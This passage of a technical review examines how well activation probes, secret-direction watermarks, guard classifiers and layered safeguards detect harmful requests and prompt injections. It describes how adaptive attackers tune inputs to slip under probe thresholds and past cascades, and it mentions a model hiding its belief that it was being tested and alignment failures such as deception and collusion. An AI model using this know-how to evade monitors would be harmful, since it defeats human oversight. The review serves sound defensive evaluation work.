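Reading the reply doesn't remove the single-target problem, though. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a linear probe that reads the first few tokens of the reply, and reported tests that included attackers who knew about the probe. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so its catch rates are no longer evidence either way.

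The paper's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. It concerns any defence that decides whether to intervene by checking, at a single layer, how closely the activation matches a harmless reference. Such a defence can't catch an attack whose activations lie within that reference, whether it checks once at the end of the prompt or at every token. This is nearly true by definition. It implies that checking more often doesn't help if every check misses the same activations, but it doesn't show that an input can produce those activations and still get a useful answer.

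### A direction the attacker doesn't know

The defences described so far all read a signal that an attacker with the model's weights can find. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) instead choose a random direction and keep it secret. They fine-tune the model so that its activations point along this direction when it writes a harmful reply and the opposite way when it writes a harmless one. The fine-tuning also penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities. To check a reply, the provider averages the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction across the reply, giving later tokens more weight.

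This is a form of coupling, except that the harm signal alerts the provider instead of triggering a refusal. The provider learns of the misuse after the model has produced the harmful answer. The monitor still depends on a single direction at each layer it reads, but the attacker doesn't know that direction. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal, so lowering the signal along one should have little effect on the signal along another.

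The researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the method except the secret and can query the model but not the monitor. This attacker can build a stand-in monitor with a different secret and tune an attack against it. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate, for one automated attack on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are guard models, and the ordinary probe used the same training data and layers as the watermark.

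| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Activation watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fitted to a monitor | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| Fitted to a stand-in | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

Fitting the attack to a stand-in made it more effective against the ordinary probe, because anyone who trains a similar probe finds a similar direction. It made the attack less effective against the watermark, whose miss rate fell to 37%. Aremu and colleagues present this fall as evidence of robustness, but an attacker who knew these figures would use the version that the watermark misses 68% of the time. A fair comparison uses each monitor's worse result, which is a miss rate of 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. The secret still helps, but much less than the results for the fitted attack suggest.

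On three other attacks that weren't fitted to a monitor, the watermark missed between 34% and 67% of harmful answers. It did better than the other monitors on two of them, but on the third it missed 46% while the ordinary probe missed 33%.

Of the harmful answers fitted to one secret, 37% also escaped a monitor with a different secret, even though random directions are almost orthogonal. The researchers suspect that some replies produce a weak signal whatever the secret is. They also tried fitting attacks to four stand-ins at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) got past a fifth. That is no better than with a single stand-in, though 16 cases are too few to rule out a modest improvement. A secret direction stops an attacker from aiming at the signal, but it can't help when the model fails to recognise the harm and so doesn't produce the signal.

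The fine-tuning lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. The method also requires the provider to keep the altered weights private, so it is unsuitable for protecting models that people can download. Anyone who had the weights could probably recover the direction with a difference of means, since the training separates harmful and harmless replies along it.

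### What carries over to users who can only send text

An attack needs one kind of access to build and may need another to carry out. Customers of a hosted model can't carry out embedding-space attacks. Nor can they easily borrow one from an open model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show why with two models that give identical outputs but whose activations differ by a random rotation. Any text that fools one model fools the other. A change to the activations that works on the first model has, on the second, only a fraction of its effect, and the average size of that fraction is about

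$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the number of entries in an activation. With 4,096 entries, this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Real models aren't random rotations of one another, but the experiments agreed. Attacks on the input vectors of one language model mostly failed on others with activations of the same length.

Text attacks developed on one model can work on others, though unpredictably. Gupta and colleagues fitted attack text to pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and were often higher for models built on the same language model. Aremu and colleagues found that attacks prepared on a watermarked Mistral model got harmful answers from an unmonitored Qwen model between 12% and 32% of the time. With the watermark in place, between 0.2% and 13% of attacks got a harmful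 answer and escaped detection.

The JBShield result falls between these cases. The successful inputs are text, so anyone could send them, but building them required the model's weights and the detector's settings. If a company hosts an open model behind a published detector, an outsider can prepare the attack on their own copy, and it should work almost as well on the hosted system. If the model and detector are private, the attacker has to rely on text prepared on another system, and Derya and Sunar didn't test whether such text transfers.

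Besides embedding-space attacks, Bailey and colleagues tried text attacks on their probes, made without access to the model's weights. The text attacks lowered every probe's recall but worked less well than the embedding-space attacks. A single embedding-space attack worked across harmful requests, but the researchers found no text that did, so each request needed its own. They tested only 20 requests, and the testers could see the probe's scores, which a customer normally can't.

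Feedback from the probe seems to help attackers a great deal. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) had a language model write conversations to fool a probe that detects high-stakes situations. The probe's miss rate rose from 8% to 64% when the model received the probe's verdicts as feedback. This test was easier than attacking a harm probe in use, because the model wrote both sides of the conversation and didn't need to get a harmful answer from another model.

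A system that blocks requests gives attackers some of this feedback, because they can see which prompts it blocks. A silent monitor like the one Aremu and colleagues tested gives them none, but they receive the harmful answer even when the monitor detects it.

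## Probes in production and on unfamiliar inputs

A probe can miss harmful requests even when nobody is trying to evade it. It is trained on one set of examples, and real users send text that differs from those examples in spelling, length and source. If these ordinary differences lower the probe's score, an attacker may not need a sophisticated search to lower it.

### Ordinary typos

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far a single typo moves an activation. They replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in prompts to three open models. At the misspelt token, the activation kept its length but turned by 43° to 56° on average. For comparison, activations from different prompts were about 35° apart in Llama-3.1-8B. Ten tokens later, the effect of the typo was below 15% of its original size.

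Turning an activation of length $R$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it $2R\sin(\theta/2)$. In the earlier geometric example, the activation had length 60 and an attacker had to move it at least 3 units to get under the threshold. A typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the last activation by 4.7°, or 4.9 units at that length. Replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4°, or 27 units. Most of this movement probably doesn't change the probe's score, because only the part along the probe's direction does.

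The researchers trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious messages from harmless ones. The 168,440 messages came from 29 public datasets, and the malicious ones included harmful requests, scams and prompt injections. The probe read the last token of the user's message. The researchers then added a few small errors near the end of each test message, such as a wrong letter, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a question mark. These errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per message.

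Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages. Adjusting the threshold couldn't recover the loss. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall fell much less, from 99.5% to 96.7%.

The typos mostly did not change how the models themselves interpreted requests. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama answered Paris, although the activation that the probe would read had rotated by 44°. In a wider check, a judge model compared 594 pairs of replies to clean and misspelt prompts, some with much heavier typos, and found that the models had interpreted both prompts the same way in 94.6% of pairs. A probe can therefore be more fragile than the model it monitors.

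A more complex classifier reading the same token did no better, losing 12.5 percentage points. Reading more tokens helped a lot, as the table of changes in recall shows. The attention probe averages over the tokens with weights that depend on the activations, and the maximum probe relies on the highest-scoring tokens.

| Probe | Tokens read | A few slips near the end | A typo in every second word |
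|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear, averaged | Last 16 | −0.9 points | −4.5 points |
| Non-linear, averaged | All | −0.3 points | −16.8 points |
| Attention | All | −0.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Maximum | All | −0.5 points | −3.9 points |

A plain average over the whole message dilutes a few bad tokens, but it can't help when half the words are misspelt.

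David and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the single-token probe. Training it on messages with random typos raised recall on misspelt messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. A typo's effect fades with distance, so the second remedy adds about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, runs the probe on the end of that text, and discards the text before the model replies. With this change, recall was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on misspelt ones.

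All these figures come from test messages drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training messages. Unfamiliar datasets reduced the probes' performance far more than typos did. When the researchers tested probes on datasets left out of training, the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, before they added any typos. On the held-out data that allowed the comparison, the linear probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 38.9%, and the added text raised it to 47.2%.

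### Probes that learn the conversation

A probe can also give a high score for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, file or web page. An AI agent working for someone else may read these instructions and follow them. These probes work in the same way as probes for harmful user requests.

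Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, messaging and travel applications, and collected about 23,000 runs per model. Researchers usually train a probe to detect planted text by labeling the moments just after the agent has read such text as positive, and all other moments in the attacked runs as negative. But the positive moments also tend to come at particular points in the conversation and after longer pieces of text. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model or the words. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to that of the probes.

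A high AUC on this test therefore doesn't show that a probe detects planted instructions. For a stricter test, the researchers compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the attack, and with harmless text in the same place. They also trained a new probe, adding the attack-free moments and harmless notices in the attack's formatting as negative examples. The table gives the median share that each probe flagged across the six models, at a threshold of 0.5.

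| Text the agent has just read | Usual training, familiar applications | Added negatives, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Added negatives, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no attack | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like the attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

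The usual probe flagged nearly everything that arrived when an attack would or that looked like an instruction. Each kind of added example mostly removed the false cue it targeted. In a separate comparison, adding only the attack-free moments cut the false alarm rate on such moments from 57% to 22%, and adding only the harmless notices cut the rate on such notices from 96% to 12%. However, the improved probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks in new applications.

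False alarms cost money when each one triggers a slower check by a language model. Suppose 1% of the texts an agent reads contain an attack. At the 0.5 threshold in familiar applications, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million texts for checking, and the improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, the checks would take 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 hours with the improved one.

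The remedy helps less when the threshold is stricter. Kale and Vishwanath also set thresholds that flagged 1% of normal texts in the training applications. In familiar applications, the improved probe then caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the usual probe caught 79%. Most of that gain came from fitting the classifier in a better way, which raised the rate to 91% without the added examples. When they set the threshold on a new application's own traffic, the usual probe caught 87% and the improved probe caught 74%. A strict threshold is higher than most harmless texts' scores, so it hides much of the false cue's effect.

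A simple word-frequency classifier, trained with the same added examples, separated AgentDojo's attacks from attack-free moments at least as well as the probe. But its thresholds transferred poorly to new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, it caught 38% of successful attacks in the new ones, while the probe caught 82%.

None of these attackers knew about the probe. Kale and Vishwanath point out that an attacker who did could exploit a probe that relies on such cues by planting instructions in unexpected places. This would lower the probe's score without changing how the model represents those instructions.

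### Long prompts to Gemini

Google DeepMind had a similar problem with prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly to avoid the cost of running a language model on every prompt. They used short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But some of their test prompts combined a request with whole codebases and were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

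The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 + 50 \times (-1)}{100} = 1.5$$

In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request raises the average only from −1 to about −0.9997. The harm signal is just as strong at the tokens that carry it, but the average no longer shows it.

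Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a stray high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance (assuming the stray scores are independent).

The researchers selected a probe that computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This compromise lets a harmful sentence stand out while reducing the effect of a single stray token. The table compares the probe with other probes and with two Gemini models prompted to classify the same inputs.

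| Detector | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: red-teaming set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 3.94% |
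| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% |

The selected probe missed only 3.03% of long attacks with few false alarms, but it missed 42.46% of the red-teaming set. The simplest probe missed 47.56% of that set, so the new design solved the problem of long inputs but did little to improve detection of disguised attacks. The third probe in the table missed very few attacks of any kind, but it flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

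In Kramár and colleagues' red-teaming set, a language model reworded each attack once, without feedback from the probe, and another check confirmed that the reworded request still got a harmful answer. They call this set adaptive, but it isn't adaptive in the sense used here. An attacker who could test inputs against the probe might do better. The researchers say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

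The researchers also tried automating the design work with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 candidates, it had closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. No detector was best on every kind of input. The one AlphaEvolve produced performed about as well as the selected probe overall, missing fewer of the red-teaming prompts (27.61%) but more of the multi-turn attacks (32.05%).

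### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many red-teaming prompts as the selected probe, but it costs over 10,000 times as much to run. A cascade uses the language model only where the probe is unsure. It has a lower threshold $t_1$ and an upper threshold $t_2$, and for a prompt with probe score $s$ it does the following:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le t_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } t_1 < s < t_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge t_2 \end{cases}$$

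With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system allows a prompt that scores 0.05, flags one that scores 0.95, and sends one that scores 0.5 to the language model.

In the tests, using a probe and sending about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either one alone. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash, but it is clearly much cheaper.

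The cascade adds less protection against an adaptive attacker than one might expect from a second detector. A prompt that scores below $t_1$ never reaches the language model, so an attacker who lowers the probe's score far enough gets past both. This is harder than evading a probe used alone, which would have a single, higher threshold. But the attacker still needs to target only the probe's score, and the language model helps only when the attacker lowers that score without getting it below $t_1$.

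Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in versions of Gemini open to the public.

### A probe in front of a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also begins with a probe, but it combines the two detectors differently. The system looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and testers found attacks in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless alone. Classifiers in the newer systems read the reply together with the prompt. A separate language model that does this for every exchange cost 50% more to run than the two earlier classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues turned to probes.

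Their probe is linear and reads the activations at every layer of the model that writes the reply. Performance fell when they used fewer layers. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

The probe was hard to train because each label describes a whole exchange, while the system has to decide before the reply is finished. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and differ only in how they end. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, even though it is harmless in both. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single stray token couldn't stop a reply.

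In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores. If this passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, the score before $\sigma$ is applied. Suppose the system refuses when the combined value is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives 1, the result is 1.55 and the system refuses. If the classifier instead gives −3, the result is −0.25 and the exchange continues. A strongly negative classifier score can thus outweigh a moderately positive probe score, and the reverse is also possible.

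In a month-long trial in December 2025, the system scored exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of them, well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first published system. But the researchers' own version of that earlier design refused only 0.073%, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit was therefore that the new system needed only about an eighth of the computing used by the one without a probe.

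As in Google's cascade, an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough avoids the second classifier. But the threshold is so low that about 5.5% of ordinary exchanges exceed it. A disguised request has to score lower than those exchanges and still get a useful answer.

### One vulnerability against thirteen

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the eight. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability in the final system, which took 30 hours to find. No method reached that level of detail on all eight questions.

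Against the earlier system with separate classifiers, testers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The rate for the final system is about a quarter of that, but one event is very little to base a rate on. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per attempt, the number found in $N$ attempts follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda N}(\lambda N)^k}{k!}$$

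A 95% interval contains the values of $\lambda N$ that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For a count of one, it runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 attempts gives 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million attempts. The same calculation for all four systems gives these results.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
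| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals for the first and last systems overlap between 10.0 and 28.1 per million. Overlapping intervals can sometimes conceal a real difference, so it's worth comparing the two directly. The final system received 22.2% of their combined attempts. If both had the same true rate, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22.2% chance of being in the final system, and the chance of finding at most one there would be

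$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A result this favourable would happen about 15% of the time even if the new system were no better, so this evidence is too weak to show that the two rates differ. If testers had made three times as many attempts and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, that chance would have been about 2%.

There is slightly better evidence for reading the reply together with the prompt, which the last three systems all do. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were truly no different from the earlier system, so few would turn up about 4% of the time. This comparison deserves some caution because the systems were grouped after the results were known. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the probe, and adding the probe neither clearly improved nor clearly weakened the defence.

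The test conditions changed as well. The four systems protected three different Claude models. Before testing the two-stage systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions, gave testers sample questions with marking criteria, changed the rewards and stopped charging attempts against a limited credit. Testers who can send attempts freely may send more of them and put less thought into each, which would lower the rate per attempt without making the system any safer. Some of the other changes probably helped the testers, so it's hard to say which way the comparison is biased overall. Attempts by one person also aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the Poisson intervals indicate.

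Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks on the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the software around the classifiers let attacks succeed during development, regardless of how good the classifiers were.

### Whether the probe and the classifier disagree

The evidence for combining a probe with a separate classifier comes from a different experiment, which used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. All the exchanges came from testers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of these static attacks, only slightly more than the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Averaging the outputs of the two worked much better than using either alone. Averaging two separate classifiers takes more compute and brought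 only a modest gain.

To explain this, the researchers measured how similarly the detectors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank the attacks in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is encouraging because detectors that make different mistakes can catch attacks that the others miss.

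A low correlation between two detectors' scores is still indirect evidence about the attacks that matter most, which are those that get past both. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 attacks, and both catch 95 and miss the same five. If they rank the 95 very differently, their correlation will be low, but an attacker who finds one of the five will still get past both.

The gain may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair of detectors on the same exchanges they used to measure success. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this probably made little difference for that pair. A more serious limit is that the recorded attacks targeted other systems. An attacker targeting the combined score would look for inputs that lower both detectors' scores, and the correlation on old attacks doesn't show how hard those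 inputs are to find.

### Internal monitors in late 2026

By autumn 2026, probes were being used to check the material that agents read as well as to detect harmful requests. Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that the company runs prompt-injection probes on software tools' output across many of its products. Their results show why the training data for such probes matters, though they tested much smaller open models, not Anthropic's.

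Companies also rely on safeguards to control who can use a model for what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If those safeguards fail, a user may get abilities the company meant to keep from the general public.

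Tests now use automated attackers as well as human ones. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October with an automated system. It compared the system with bounties run between April and September. Hundreds of people had taken part in the bounty programme. A low success rate among human testers, like the one in the January study, may therefore understate what an attacker with good automated tools could find.

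Anthropic has also begun to use internal signals for more than detecting harmful requests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the second model can rebuild it well, the description must have kept much of the information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike a probe, which detects only what its designers chose in advance, a description can reveal something they hadn't thought to look for.

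Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic considers such monitoring more urgent than before because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads only their text may therefore miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

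## When several safeguards protect better than one

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a developer can use several and refuse a request whenever any of them flags it. Such a safeguard stack lets a harmful request through only if every safeguard misses it. How often that happens depends on how many harmful requests each safeguard misses and how much those misses overlap.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

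Suppose two safeguards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of harmful requests, and let $\phi$ (phi) be the correlation between their misses. It is zero if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, and positive if they tend to miss the same requests. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to language models. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two safeguards that examine the same requests.

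Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, where 0.09 is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). The table gives more cases.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
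| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second safeguard still nearly halves the misses, though multiplying the miss rates would suggest a tenfold reduction. The relative error from multiplying grows as the safeguards improve. If two safeguards each miss 1% of requests, a correlation of only 0.1 lets through 11 times as many requests as multiplying would suggest.

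As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, an added safeguard reduces misses whenever it blocks any harmful request that the existing one lets through. Its value therefore depends on how many of those requests it catches, and it may catch a much smaller share of them than of harmful requests overall. In the example with 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, the added safeguard catches 90% of all harmful requests but only 45% of those that the existing one misses.

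The formula doesn't cover a cascade like Google's, because the two detectors don't examine the same requests.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The hope is that the teams make different mistakes. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and for a long time interested mainly people who built safety-critical systems, because each extra version was expensive. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have begun experimenting with it again.

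The hope that separately written programs fail independently was largely untested before *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). For that study, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

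Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such tests, given each program's failure rate. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular California program, which failed 936 times in all, failed on every one of those tests. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have failed exactly as often as the Virginia program alone. Yet the correlation (phi) between their failures is only 0.59, the highest value possible for these two programs, because phi can't reach 1 when the failure rates differ. The weaker of two safeguards can therefore add nothing even when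 the correlation between their failures is well below 1.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked the same special case when checking whether three points lie on a line. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't think the specification was to blame.

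The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently, and hadn't concluded that extra versions were useless.

Their data show a large benefit. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a majority vote among three of the programs was, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single programs. In another experiment they describe, a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had alone.

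### How shared difficulty produces shared failure

Failures that share a source are called common-cause failures. The source can be obvious, such as a power supply that serves two machines, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that it can also be the difficulty of the task alone.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$. If two teams work without influencing each other, the chance that both programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

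$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the programs' failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some inputs are nearly always harder than others, so separately written programs fail together more often than that product, even if the teams had no contact.

The same calculation applies to safeguards. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are fairly easy to detect and any safeguard misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and any safeguard misses 55%. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. Two safeguards with no other connection both miss

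$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 3.25\%$$

That is more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying the two miss rates, and it corresponds to a phi of 0.25. If one safeguard missed a request, the request is more likely to be hard, so the other safeguard is more likely to have missed it too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

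$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two safeguards do badly on the same inputs and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Suppose half of harmful requests are in English and half are in Yoruba. Safeguard A misses 2% of the English requests and 18% of the Yoruba ones, and safeguard B does the opposite. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same request only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. If both were weak in Yoruba instead, the figure would be 1.64%.

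Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They also warn against choosing a second program only because it differs from the first. If program B is much less reliable than program A, B may still fail on most of the inputs where A fails, and another program written by A's method could be the better choice.

A model trained to refuse when its harm signal is high and a probe that reads the same signal have almost the same difficulty function. A request that lowers the signal is hard for both to catch, so the pair gives little more protection than either one alone. The code-disguised requests that Chua and colleagues tested are a likely example. A guard model that processes the text with its own network has a better chance of catching them. But if its developers trained it on similar examples, the same disguises may be hard for it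 too, just as the same geometry was hard for the students.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked the same question about AI safety techniques in general. They start with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time and protect no better than one.

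They chose seven techniques:

- training on human feedback;
- training on feedback from another AI;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which reads or changes directions in a model's activations and includes circuit breakers;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals;
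- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can solve, and a model learns from the results.

They compared these with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling to bear its cost. AI may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow task may make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may not be much easier than producing one. A model may also generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways.

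Dung and Mai judged each combination by reasoning from published work and ran no experiments. In the table, "yes" means they consider the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
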